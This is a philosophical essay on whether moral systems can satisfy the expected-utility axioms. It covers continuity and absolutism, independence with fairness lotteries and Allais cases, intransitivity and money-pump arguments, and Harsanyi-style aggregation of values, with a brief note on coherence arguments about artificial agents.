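If every life saved counts for 1, these problems disappear, but the ban on killing is no longer absolute. The duty not to kill is outweighed when enough lives are at stake, as it could be in the mafia example. Huemer recommends this moderate duty to absolutists because it lets them give rights and justice very great but finite weight.

The drawback is that tiny probabilities can decide what you ought to do. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two quadrillion lives has an expected value of 2,000 lives, so you ought to take it over saving 1,000 people for certain. Similarly, if you are unsure which moral theory is right, a theory on which the stakes are vast can outweigh the others even if you think it is unlikely to be true.

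Beckstead and Thomas argue that we can't avoid both kinds of trouble. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you die shortly afterwards.

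If you would refuse at some point however much the devil added, Beckstead and Thomas call you *timid*. If you would always accept some such offer, transitivity implies that the final ticket is better than a guaranteed year, and they call you *reckless*. The only alternative is to give up transitivity. They show that someone who maximises expected value is timid if they place an upper limit on value and reckless if they don't. They think both timidity and recklessness are implausible for many kinds of goods, and that timidity about bad things, such as years of misery, is if anything harder to defend.

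Absolutists who give up continuity do not escape the problem, because the two-component system is more extreme than any reckless one. A reckless person lets a tiny chance decide only if the stakes are large enough, while the two-component absolutist lets any chance of a single killing outweigh everything else. Capping benefits still leaves a version of the problem. If every wrongful killing subtracts another 1,000 without limit, a minute chance of enough killings will outweigh any benefit. If the total subtracted for killings has a limit too, each further victim matters less than the one before.

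### Which absolutists have a utility function

Someone who forbids every certain killing but lets benefits justify some risks of killing can have an ordinary utility function, provided they accept a cap on how much benefits can count. If the cap is lower than the harm of a killing, no benefit can justify a risk above some fixed level short of certainty. If benefits can approach the harm of a killing without reaching it, as headaches approach the harm of a death on Smith's scale, a large enough benefit can justify any risk short of certainty.

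Some people set a separate limit on risk and let benefits decide everything below it. If they give the verdict about Ronnie that the limit implies, they can't have a utility function. Adding a second component to the function doesn't help, because their system violates independence as well as continuity.

Someone who won't accept any chance of killing, whatever the benefit, also has no ordinary utility function. Their system satisfies every axiom except continuity, and Smith doubts that every viable view about value has to satisfy continuity. Such a person won't drive to the airport, because driving carries some chance of killing someone, and the usual objection is that their morality is absurdly demanding. That is a good reason to reject their view, but it is a moral judgment about how much risk people may take and doesn't show that the view is inconsistent.

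## Independence, fairness and attitudes to risk

A moral system can rank every option and forbid nothing absolutely, yet still have no utility function because it violates the independence axiom. Ben used this axiom when he replaced late repayment with an equally ranked gamble inside a larger plan. Without it, he could still place each outcome on a scale from worst to best, but those positions wouldn't determine how to rank a plan with several possible outcomes.

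Savage used a related axiom, the sure-thing principle, which concerns events instead of given probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's moral version, you can't influence whether some event occurs. If you ought to choose A supposing that it occurs, and also supposing that it doesn't, then you ought to choose A. Similarly, if two options have the same result when a coin lands heads, only their results on tails should affect how they compare.

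The argument for both axioms is that only one of a lottery's possible results can happen. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, contrast lotteries with goods that people consume together. A steak can improve the wine you drink with it. But if a coin toss decides whether you get steak or wine, the steak you would have had on heads can't improve the wine you get on tails. The value of the result you get should therefore not depend on what you would have got otherwise.

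This reasoning is convincing for choices about wine, but less obviously so for moral choices, where it may matter whether the person who got nothing ever had a chance, or whether somebody risked lives that were otherwise safe.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

Suppose you have one kidney to give and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, yet many people think tossing a coin is better than either. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) used a similar case against the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. The kidney version comes from *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023).

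| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney under either option. If it lands tails, the toss gives it to Bob instead, which is equally good. Independence therefore implies that the toss is no better than giving the kidney to Ann, so anyone who thinks it is better violates the axiom. The two options also have the same expected utility, because 0.5 × u(Ann gets it) + 0.5 × u(Bob gets it) equals u(Ann gets it) when the two utilities are equal.

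Epstein and Segal mention the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because people with equal rights should have an equal footing and partly because a lottery guards against partiality. Only the first reason challenges independence, because it would apply even if the person choosing had no prejudices. The second is consistent with independence, since a lottery that prevents partiality changes what is likely to happen.

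### What it costs to put fairness into the outcome

Broome defends the usual reply, that a fair toss changes the outcome. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" is better than "Bob goes without and never had a chance", so the two options no longer have equally good results however the coin lands. This distinction is allowed under Broome's limit on redescribing outcomes, because unfairness can justify a preference. It also passes a looser test from Philip Pettit, which Thoma reports, that counts outcomes as different if they differ in some quality the agent cares about.

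But the outcome has to record the lottery's exact odds, not just whether there was a lottery. A lottery that gives Bob a 1 per cent chance is hardly fairer than giving the kidney straight to Ann, while one that gives him a 40 per cent chance is nearly as fair as an even toss. Once the odds are included, each lottery has its own outcomes. This raises Wedgwood's difficulty about the army and the church again, because no option can guarantee the outcome "Ann gets the kidney after an even toss". Independence still holds, but it no longer constrains how one lottery compares with another.

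Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence. In their "chance-sensitive" theory, the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery it came from, and the value of a lottery is the average of these values. They concede that the theory may permit too much without further constraints.

Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes unchanged and drop independence instead. One formula their theory allows multiplies together each person's expected utility. Suppose having the kidney is worth 2 to each patient and going without is worth 1. Giving it to Ann scores 2 × 1 = 2. An even toss gives each of them an expected utility of 1.5 and scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If Ann has a two-thirds chance and Bob one third, the score is about 2.22, and swapping their chances doesn't change it. A person who used this formula would have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking and could calculate every score. They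 would still have no utility function in the sense at issue, because the score of a lottery isn't the expected score of its outcomes.

Epstein and Segal argue that once Ann has won the toss, giving her the kidney is best, because Bob has had his chance and the two no longer have equal claims. This is their answer to the objection that, since there is still one kidney and two patients who need it, whatever made a toss better than a gift the first time should make you toss again, and go on tossing forever.

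Harsanyi objected that the accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery, and asked why an official one should be fairer. Epstein and Segal think it needn't be, because another lottery helps only when the options are still equally good, and the natural lottery may have broken the tie. But their theory leaves open when we should start counting chances, so it doesn't settle whether Ann and Bob already had their chance at birth.

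These answers make Diamond's view coherent, but they imply that Bob's claim to the kidney is weaker because of something that could have happened to him and didn't. The argument for independence ruled out reasons of that kind. Someone who finds such a reason natural has grounds to reject the axiom, but anyone who finds it absurd should probably not care whether the coin is tossed.

### Allais's choices with lives at stake

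The French economist Maurice Allais raised a different problem in 1953 with two choices between gambles for money. The same pattern arises with lives. Suppose 200 people are in danger and the result of each rescue plan depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up:

| Plan | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 saved | 100 saved | 100 saved |
| B | 200 saved | None saved | 100 saved |
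| C | 100 saved | 100 saved | None saved |
| D | 200 saved | None saved | None saved |

It seems reasonable to choose A over B, because B risks saving nobody when you could be sure of saving 100. It also seems reasonable to choose D over C. You will probably save nobody either way, and D could save twice as many people with a slightly lower chance of success.

But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A matches C and B matches D. If the other 89 tickets make no difference, you ought to choose A over B if and only if you ought to choose C over D. Choosing A requires

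0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(200) + 0.01·u(none)

and choosing D requires the opposite. No utilities fit both choices, however cautious the person is.

Savage, who at first made the same choices himself, and Howard Raiffa concluded that this pattern is irrational. With lives at stake, there is also a moral argument against choosing A. If A saves 100 of the 200 people at random, each has a 50 per cent chance of survival. Under B, each has a 10 per cent chance from the first ten tickets and half of 89 per cent from the last group, a total of 54.5 per cent. So B is better than A for everyone in danger, and D is better for everyone than C (10 per cent against 5.5). A person who follows ex ante Pareto will choose B and D, which is consistent with independence.

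Moving from A to B lowers the survival chance of 100 particular people from 100 to 99 per cent, and moving from C to D lowers it from 11 to 10. Each of them loses one percentage point either way, and each of the others gains ten. Perhaps A seems right because we imagine the 100 as safe unless we gamble with them. But to defend A and D together, one has to hold that losing a percentage point matters more when it removes certainty than when the chance is already lower.

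### Buchak's weighting of risk

Lara Buchak (2013) built a theory on this idea. For a lottery with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

u(low) + r(p)·(u(high) − u(low))

A gamble with two possible outcomes guarantees at least the worse one. Its value is the value of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the difference between the two, where p is the chance of the better outcome. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious. Suppose every life counts for 1, and a plan has an even chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. For the cautious person, the plan's value is 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so saving 30 people for certain is better, although the plan saves 50 on average.

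With more than two outcomes, we add up the improvements in steps, each weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. The four plans then get these values:

- A: 100
- B: 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01
- C: 0.11² × 100 = 1.21
- D: 0.10² × 200 = 2

So this person chooses A and D. A fall in the chance of success from 1 to 0.99 lowers r by 0.0199, while a fall from 0.11 to 0.10 lowers it by only 0.0021.

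Buchak regards such people as consistent because she treats valuing outcomes and weighing risks as separate matters. Two people could value every outcome alike and still disagree about how far a better average makes up for a worse minimum. The minimum and the spread of results are properties of a whole lottery, so comparing lotteries one state at a time misses them. Her agents still have complete and transitive rankings, and they never rank an option below another that does no better in any state.

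Buchak's theory is particularly attractive in ethics because it lets agents count every life equally and express all their caution through r. A person who maximises expected utility can be cautious about the number of lives saved only by giving each further life less value, which is what Smith objected to in the cap on benefits. But the earlier conflict with ex ante Pareto remains. If the certain plan saves 30 out of 100 people at random, each of the 100 would have a better chance of being saved under the plan that Buchak's agent rejects.

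Defenders of expected utility can again redescribe the outcomes. Some economists count the disappointment of getting less than one expected as part of the outcome, and Paul Weirich counts the risks someone took to reach it. In the moral case, saving nobody after turning down a certain rescue might be worse than saving nobody when failure was likely all along. This would explain both choices, but only if the difference is surprisingly large. If every life counts for 1 and the extra badness is x, plan B has an expected utility of 109 − 0.01x. This is lower than plan A's only if x exceeds 900, so the extra badness of gambling and losing would have to outweigh 900 deaths. The figure is smaller if further lives count for less, but Buchak's theory was attractive because it avoided that assumption. Other defenders argue, in a kind of money-pump argument, that agents who violate independence will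 do badly in a series of choices.

### Why caution doesn't explain the coin toss

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Buchak's theory does not also justify the coin toss between Ann and Bob. If we apply her formula to the overall result, the toss has two equally good outcomes, so u(high) − u(low) is zero and the toss is worth the same as giving the kidney to either patient outright. If we apply it to each patient separately, with r(p) = p² and the kidney worth 1, a half chance is worth 0.25 to each. The toss is then worth 0.5 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either of them. A planner who adds up these values should avoid the toss because of the risk it imposes.

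The planner can still favour the toss if they dislike inequality strongly enough. When both patients have the same attitude to risk and the planner respects ex ante Pareto, Bradley and Stefánsson prove that the toss is better if and only if the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk. For example, suppose a planner can give $100 to one of two people or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If an even chance of $100 is worth $50 to each of them, and the planner thinks that giving one person $100 is only as good as giving both $40, the toss is better. It would be worse if the chance were worth only $30 to each.

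A moral system can also incorporate other people's attitudes to risk directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, adding about six months to everyone's life, or prevent rare fatal accidents, adding three months on average. A cautious public might prefer to prevent the accidents. Buchak argues that when we know a person's attitude to risk, we should use it to evaluate the effects on them. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to be more cautious on someone's behalf than they are themselves. If Buchak is right, even a moral system that isn't otherwise cautious will violate independence whenever it uses a cautious person's attitude to risk.

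Unknown probabilities cause similar trouble. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example used coloured balls in an urn, but the same problem arises with a patient who has one of three strains of a disease. The chance of the red strain is one third, and the rest is divided between white and yellow in an unknown way. A drug that cures only red seems better than one that cures only white, because we know its chance of working. For the same reason, a drug that cures white and yellow seems better than one that cures red and yellow. But the second pair of drugs differs from the first only in also curing yellow, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers red to white should also prefer red and yellow to white and yellow. The violation comes from a dislike of not knowing the odds, which Bradley and Stefánsson think Buchak's kind of theory can't fully explain.

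### The wrong of endangering someone

*Counterfactual desirability*, also by Bradley and Stefánsson, treats Allais's and Diamond's cases together. In both, the value of a result depends on what could have happened instead. They extend Jeffrey's decision theory to cover claims about what would have happened otherwise, and show that someone who cares about these alternatives can still maximise a measure of desirability, though not expected utility in the standard sense.

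Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum are sceptical about using expected utility in ethics at all. One reason for such scepticism is that a reckless act may wrong someone even if it hurts nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who speeds past a woman on a crossing and just misses her may have violated her rights or failed to treat her as an end in herself. But expected utility theory requires an outcome's utility not to depend on its probability or on what else might have happened.

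One reply is that the man chose wrongly given what he knew, but that this doesn't make the outcome any worse. We would blame Jill for prescribing one of the two risky drugs even if it happened to cure her patient. The drive's low expected utility already explains why he shouldn't have risked it, so including the danger in the outcome as well seems to count it twice. But this explains only why we may criticise him, not why the woman in particular should have a complaint. She does have one if people have a right not to be endangered as well as a right not to be hurt.

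Even if she has that right, the ranking of acts may not change. Suppose that exposing her to a risk p of death is a wrong of size kp, and that her death would have a disutility of D. The total counted against the drive is then pD + kp = p(D + k). We could get the same ranking by ignoring the wrong and raising the disutility of her death from D to D + k. The wrong threatens independence only if it is not proportional to the risk. That seems likely, since ordinary careful driving also carries some risk and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs passers-by. But if the wrong begins only above some level of risk, then, as with the two skiers, we need to know how to treat many small risks that add up.

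Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", so he avoids fixing a level of risk. Careful driving passes this test if everyone may drive and everyone gains from the roads, but a factory that exposes a village to the same chance of death fails it if the villagers get nothing in return. His test conflicts with another assumption behind expected utility theory, that what we may do depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

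A defender could add "exposed to a risk from which she gained nothing" to the description of the outcome, and Broome's limit would allow it. Each outcome would then have to describe how a society shares out its risks. Utilities for such outcomes would be hard to find by comparing gambles between them, because a gamble between two ways of sharing risks is itself another way of sharing risks.

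## Transitivity and the money-pump arguments

Transitivity is harder to doubt than the other three axioms, but some philosophers reject it on moral grounds. Stuart Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that A can be better than B, and B better than C, all things considered, without A being better than C. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of his sequences. Each outcome is the experience of a single person:

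- A: a year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly milder pain
- C: 10,000 years of pain that is slightly milder again

The sequence continues in this way to Z, which is 10^50 years of mild pain. B seems worse than A because it lasts a hundred times as long and hurts almost as much. For the same reason, each later outcome seems worse than the one before it. If transitivity holds, Z is worse than A. Yet many people judge that Z is better, because they think no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony.

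Rachels explains this by arguing that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Duration can make up for a small difference in intensity, but not for a difference in kind. Larry Temkin defends a similar view, and sequences like this one take up at least half of his book *Rethinking the Good*.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, because if the reductions in pain keep shrinking, the sequence may never reach a mild pain. That is true of some sequences, but this one gets from agony to mild pain in 25 steps, so the steps can't all be negligible.

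### Which judgment to give up

Broome replies that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, as other comparatives are. If one parcel is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, the first must be heavier than the third. If he is right, the 25 judgments about neighbours and the judgment about A and Z can't all be true. Broome would give up the judgment about A and Z. It is the hardest one to imagine, since the universe is only about 14 billion years old.

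But someone can restate the challenge without the word "better" by saying that one ought to choose A when the only alternative is B, B when the only alternative is C, and so on, and Z when the only alternative is A. These verdicts don't contradict each other. Brown's dominance condition would make every option wrong in a choice among all 26, but one might reject that condition. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that we can settle which option in a whole sequence is best in several ways, none of which depends on whether we accept transitivity.

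One can instead deny that every outcome is worse than the one before. Suppose we score the badness of each outcome as the intensity of its pain, from 26 for A down to 1 for Z, multiplied by t/(t + 1), where t is its length in years. A scores 13, B 24.8, C 24.0 and Z about 1. This ranking is transitive, and Z is better than A, as it seemed to be. But only B is worse than the outcome before it, and from C onwards each outcome is better than the one before. To deny just one step, we would need a sharp break between two pains that feel almost the same.

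Hájek and Rabinowicz make this easier to accept. They discuss a sequence of populations but think their answer applies to other sequences too. They argue that some of the steps lead only to something "almost better", and that this relation can form a cycle although "better" can't. Suppose there are 25 acceptable ways to weigh intensity against duration. Each puts the sharp break at a different step and ranks everything on the mild side above everything on the intense side. Then, for any two neighbours, 24 of the 25 ways give the ranking that seemed right, but all 25 rank Z above A. This explains why each step looks so convincing, and it requires only a set of utility functions, like Patricia's, rather than a failure of transitivity.

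### Paying for what one already has

Anyone who keeps all 26 judgments faces a different objection, that their ranking defeats their own ends. Suppose a trustee plans to spend a bequest on a hospice. He ranks the hospice above a clinic, the clinic above a school, and the school above the hospice. When someone offers to switch the money to the school, and then from the school to the clinic, he accepts both times. They then offer to switch it back to the hospice for £1,000. He ranks the hospice far enough above the clinic to pay the fee, so he ends up with what he started with, minus £1,000.

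This is a money pump, but a trustee who knew what was coming would avoid it. He would foresee that accepting the clinic leads to the hospice with a fee, which he ranks below the school, so he would stop at the school. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore puts the fee first:

1. The trustee can pay £1,000 to keep the hospice and end the negotiation.
2. If he refuses, he can switch to the clinic.
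3. If he refuses that too, he can switch to the school or keep the hospice for free.

At the third offer he would choose the school over the hospice. At the second, he would therefore be choosing between the clinic and the school, and would take the clinic. So at the first, he is in effect choosing between paying a fee to keep the hospice and ending up with the clinic. He pays the fee because he looks ahead, even though he could have kept the hospice for nothing by refusing every offer.

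The method works for circles of any length, including Rachels's. Suppose a person is due to suffer A, and their first offer is A with an extra hour of agony. If they refuse, they can switch to B, then to C, and so on up to Z. At the last offer they would take Z over A. At the offer before it they would take Y, because they prefer Y to Z. The same reasoning applies to each earlier switch, so refusing the first offer would lead them to B. They prefer A with the extra hour to B, so they accept a year and an hour of agony. They could have had the year alone by refusing every offer, or the mild pain by waiting for the last one.

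The trustee might object that "the hospice, with a fee I could have avoided" is a worse outcome than "the hospice, with a fee". Gustafsson allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to care about the difference, a condition close to Broome's limit on redescription. Gustafsson thinks it wouldn't be rational here. This is less clear in a moral case, since a trustee might well think it wrong to waste other people's money.

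### A pump for a ranking with gaps

Patricia's ranking has no circle, but she can also end up worse off. Suppose she has an offer to be an artist with the extra $1,000. She may swap it for the banker's job, since neither is better. For the same reason, she may then swap the banker's job for the artist's job at the original salary, which leaves her with the job she started with and $1,000 less.

Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this pump to Ruth Chang and points out that Patricia's ranking doesn't force her into it, because she could refuse either swap without going against any preference. The trustee, by contrast, had to act as he did if he chose by his ranking at each stage.

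Gustafsson tries to construct a pump that does force her. Patricia starts with the artist's job and gets up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

1. She can keep the artist's job and pay $100.
2. She can keep the artist's job and pay $200.
3. She can become a banker.
4. She can become a banker and pay $100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the artist's job and pays nothing. At the fourth offer she may accept or refuse, because the small fee doesn't make the two careers comparable. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her a banker who has paid a fee, and couldn't lead to anything better than being a banker who hasn't. Gustafsson argues that taking such a risk is irrational, so she would accept the third offer. At the second, she may either pay $200 or go on to become a banker. Refusing the first offer might then cost her $200 and couldn't lead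 to anything better than paying $100, so she pays $100 for a job she already had.

### From pumps to all four axioms

Gustafsson wants to derive the whole of expected utility theory from arguments like these. Transitivity requires more than a ban on circles, because someone might rank A above B but think that C ties with both. He deals with such cases by building three gambles on three possible events:

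| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gamble 1 does better than gamble 2 in the first event and at least as well in the others. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. This turns the tie into a cycle of preferences, and the trustee's money pump applies to it.

The money pump for independence can work against the cautious rescuer who follows Buchak's theory and squares probabilities. She starts with plan A, which saves 100 people whichever of the 100 tickets is drawn. If the ticket is among the first 11, she can switch to a gamble that saves 200 people on ten of those tickets and nobody on the other. She would switch, because she would then value the gamble at (10/11)² × 200, or about 165. But a plan to switch is plan B, which she now values at only 99.01. If she can rule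 out the switch by giving up the equivalent of half a life, she will do so and end up with 99.5, although she could have had 100 by keeping to plan A.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. An absolutist who won't accept any chance of killing will pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-million risk, a one-in-a-billion risk or any smaller one, so an exploiter could collect the sum in return for practically nothing. Gustafsson concedes that this may be less obviously irrational. By the absolutist's own ranking it isn't a loss, because each payment gets him a lower chance of killing someone.

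Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, reaches completeness, transitivity and independence without an exploiter, and his argument concerns ethics from the start. He imagines a theory that states which choices are acceptable at every point in a decision tree, a diagram of the successive choices and chance events a person might face. He imposes three conditions:

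- The theory covers every logically possible finite tree.
- What is acceptable at a given point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead.
- If two trees make the same consequences available, with the same probabilities, the theory accepts the same ones in both.

The gaps in Patricia's preferences violate these conditions. Suppose that when she chooses directly among the artist's job, the better-paid artist's job and the banker's job, only the better-paid artist's job is acceptable. If she instead decides first whether to take the ordinary artist's job, and chooses between the other two if she refuses it, both of those are acceptable, so she may become a banker after all. Now suppose the banker's job is also acceptable in the direct choice, but she decides first whether to take the better-paid artist's job, and chooses between the ordinary artist's job and the banker's if she refuses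 it. She may become a banker only if she may refuse the better-paid artist's job. But after refusing it, she may also take the ordinary artist's job, which is worse than the one she refused.

Hammond needs a separate condition for continuity, since a ranking with lexical priority satisfies the other three without being continuous. He also admits that his third condition has no content until we decide which consequences are ethically relevant. The same is true when we rewrite duties as a ranking.

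### Sticking to a plan

All these arguments except the one for continuity assume that a person chooses at each stage by looking only at what is still ahead. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, credits Edward McClennen (1990) with the main alternative, resolute choice. A resolute person picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even if they later reach an option they would otherwise prefer. The cautious rescuer could decide on plan A and refuse the gamble when it came. The person facing a year of agony could decide to wait for the mild pain.

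Gustafsson distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects all of them. If the rescuer refuses the gamble while still preferring it, she acts against her own judgment, and her reason for making the plan no longer applies. If making the plan changes her preference, she escapes by giving up the ranking that made the pump possible, and the pump was meant to show that she should give it up. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute person. But he thinks that the rationality of an action is a local matter and that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute.

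This doesn't settle the matter for someone who only wants resolute choice to be *permitted*. Resolute choice is also less strange in ethics than in trade. Most people think a promise can give someone a reason to do something they would otherwise rather not do, and a rescuer who has told 100 people that they are safe has a reason not to gamble with their lives. Hammond would count the rescuer's resolution, and whether she kept it, among the consequences. That lets her system satisfy his second condition, but it makes the outcomes depend on their history.

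For a ranking with gaps, a weaker kind of resolution is enough. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Patricia may swap the better-paid artist's job for the banker's, but she may not then move to the ordinary artist's job. The rule also protects her against Gustafsson's four offers. She can refuse the first offer without risk, because once she has refused to pay $100 she won't pay $200, and once she has refused the banker's job she won't take it with a fee.

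Unlike the rescuer's resolution, this rule never makes Patricia choose an option she considers worse. Thornley's proof assumes that her preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can foresee her own choices. Under these assumptions, she wouldn't reach a later stage unless it offered something no worse than anything she had turned down, so the rule always allows at least one option. It can't exclude an option that is better than all the others, because it would then have to exclude the others too.

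Gustafsson answers that the job Patricia refused is a sunk cost. When she chooses between the ordinary artist's job and the banker's, neither is better, and she can no longer get the extra $1,000, so he sees no reason why it should matter. He thinks that even if she is certain she will follow a rule like Thornley's, breaking it wouldn't be irrational, and her first swap is irrational whatever she does later. This seems too strong. When neither option is better, a person may choose either, so Patricia needs no special justification for choosing the one that avoids waste. And if she knows she will stay with the banker's job, it is hard to see what is wrong with taking it.

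Petersen develops the idea into a rule that lets a person pick any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that someone who follows it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. One worry is that repeated choices will make this person act as though their ranking had no gaps. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves this change to the start, when the person picks a plan and then acts as if their preferences were complete.

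Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. This is a good reply for a moral system, because a utility function has to fit what the system permits and not just what the person happens to do. If Patricia becomes a banker, we could assign a higher utility to banking and explain everything she did. We would still be wrong to say that her system had ruled out becoming an artist. (The reply is less direct when options appear that she hadn't thought of. Petersen proves that even then some gaps always remain.)

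If Thornley is right about preferential gaps, much of Gustafsson's programme is in doubt, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the stronger forms of independence, and continuity all assume completeness. The argument against cyclic preferences and the money pump against the rescuer don't assume completeness, so their success depends on whether resolute choice is a good reply to them.

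### Are there coherence theorems?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that a large family of "coherence theorems" leads to expected utility. On his account, anyone whose choices don't fit the theory could do better by their own standards. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten dialysis machines, he saves one person instead of thirty. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life.

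Yudkowsky works through an example with apples and oranges, and the same arithmetic applies when Robert cares about different groups of patients. Suppose the hospital can save eight old people and one child. Robert gives up the eight old people to save two more children, then gives up one child to save two old people, and another to save three. He now saves five old people and one child, so he has let three old people die for nothing. We can see this without deciding how many old people a child is worth.

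Thornley answers that the coherence theorems don't exist. He finds that none of the results people cite states that agents who don't maximise expected utility will accept a needless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that people can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose, restrict degrees of belief but not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding losses with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who don't maximise expected utility will accept a needless loss, but they need assumptions that one can deny, such as that Patricia won't follow Thornley's rule.

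Thornley seems right about this, and Robert's case supports him. A hospital with no view on how to compare children with old people could still avoid the wasteful swaps by following Thornley's rule. Its final decision might fit some exchange rate, but it would have regarded several others as equally acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Thornley were both writing about artificial agents, where the dispute is partly about whether sufficiently advanced systems will come to satisfy the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Even if competition did push artificial agents towards the axioms, that would not be evidence that a moral system ought to satisfy them.

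### Whose loss a money pump reveals

A money pump counts against a ranking only if it ends in a loss, and whether it does depends on some ranking. The trustee thinks the hospice without a fee is better than the hospice with one. But he also thinks the school is better than the hospice, the clinic better than the school, and the hospice with a fee better than the clinic. By those last three judgments, he gained at every step. The pump alone doesn't show why he should revise one of them rather than the first, since he could just as consistently stop caring about the £1,000.

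That is absurd because £1,000 would pay for care that somebody needs, and he is surer of this than of his ranking of the three projects. Likewise, anyone who accepts Rachels's judgments is surely more confident that an extra hour of agony is bad than that B is worse than A. So they have good reason to change something, but it is the ordinary kind of reason, in which a firm moral judgment outweighs a weaker one.

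Isaac Levi denied that losses spread over a series of choices show anything about rationality, and accepted only arguments about a single choice. Rabinowicz questions that distinction in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), but doesn't think pragmatic arguments establish that a constraint is inherently rational.

A moral system also has more reason than a trader to take the past into account. Promises, gratitude and punishment all depend on the past, and so does the judgment that Bob has had his chance once Ann wins the toss for the kidney. Gustafsson would include whatever matters about the past in the outcome. But then some of the choices he needs for his argument can never arise, as with the outcomes that recorded a fair toss. He acknowledges that the possibility of each pump is a substantive assumption.

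It also matters who bears the loss. A trader who trades in a circle loses his own money, and may think his tastes are worth it. Robert's swaps kill three patients, who would have a complaint against him whether or not decision theorists judged him irrational. That complaint is a strong moral reason to avoid circles and pointless reversals. But as long as he doesn't harm patients by changing his mind partway through, it gives him no reason to fix how many old people a child is worth.

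## Combining several values held by one person

Deciding how many old people a child is worth is one way to combine two values into a single ranking. A person with several terminal values, such as honesty, kindness and fairness, faces the same task, because each value gives a ranking of the person's options. If the overall ranking has a utility function, the simplest form that function could take is a weighted sum with one term for each value.

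### Harsanyi's theorem with values in place of people

Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which Diamond attacked with his coin toss, relies on a theorem from 1955 about how the welfare of different people combines. The mathematics is the same if we replace the people with values. There are three premises:

- For each value, the ranking of lotteries by that value alone goes by the expected value of some utility function.
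- The overall ranking also goes by the expected value of some utility function.
- Two lotteries that tie on every value tie overall.

It follows that an outcome's overall utility is a weighted sum of its utilities on the separate values, plus a constant:

U(O) = w₁·u₁(O) + w₂·u₂(O) + … + c

In Hammond's version for people, decisions ought to maximise the expected sum of everyone's welfare, once each person's welfare is on a suitable scale.

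The proof starts from the third premise, by which a lottery's overall expected utility depends only on its list of expected scores, one for each value. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each expected score of the mixture lies halfway between the scores of the originals. By the second premise, the mixture's overall expected utility also lies halfway between those of the originals. The same is true of mixtures in any other proportion. So overall utility changes at a constant rate as the list of scores moves along any straight line, and only a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant behaves this way.

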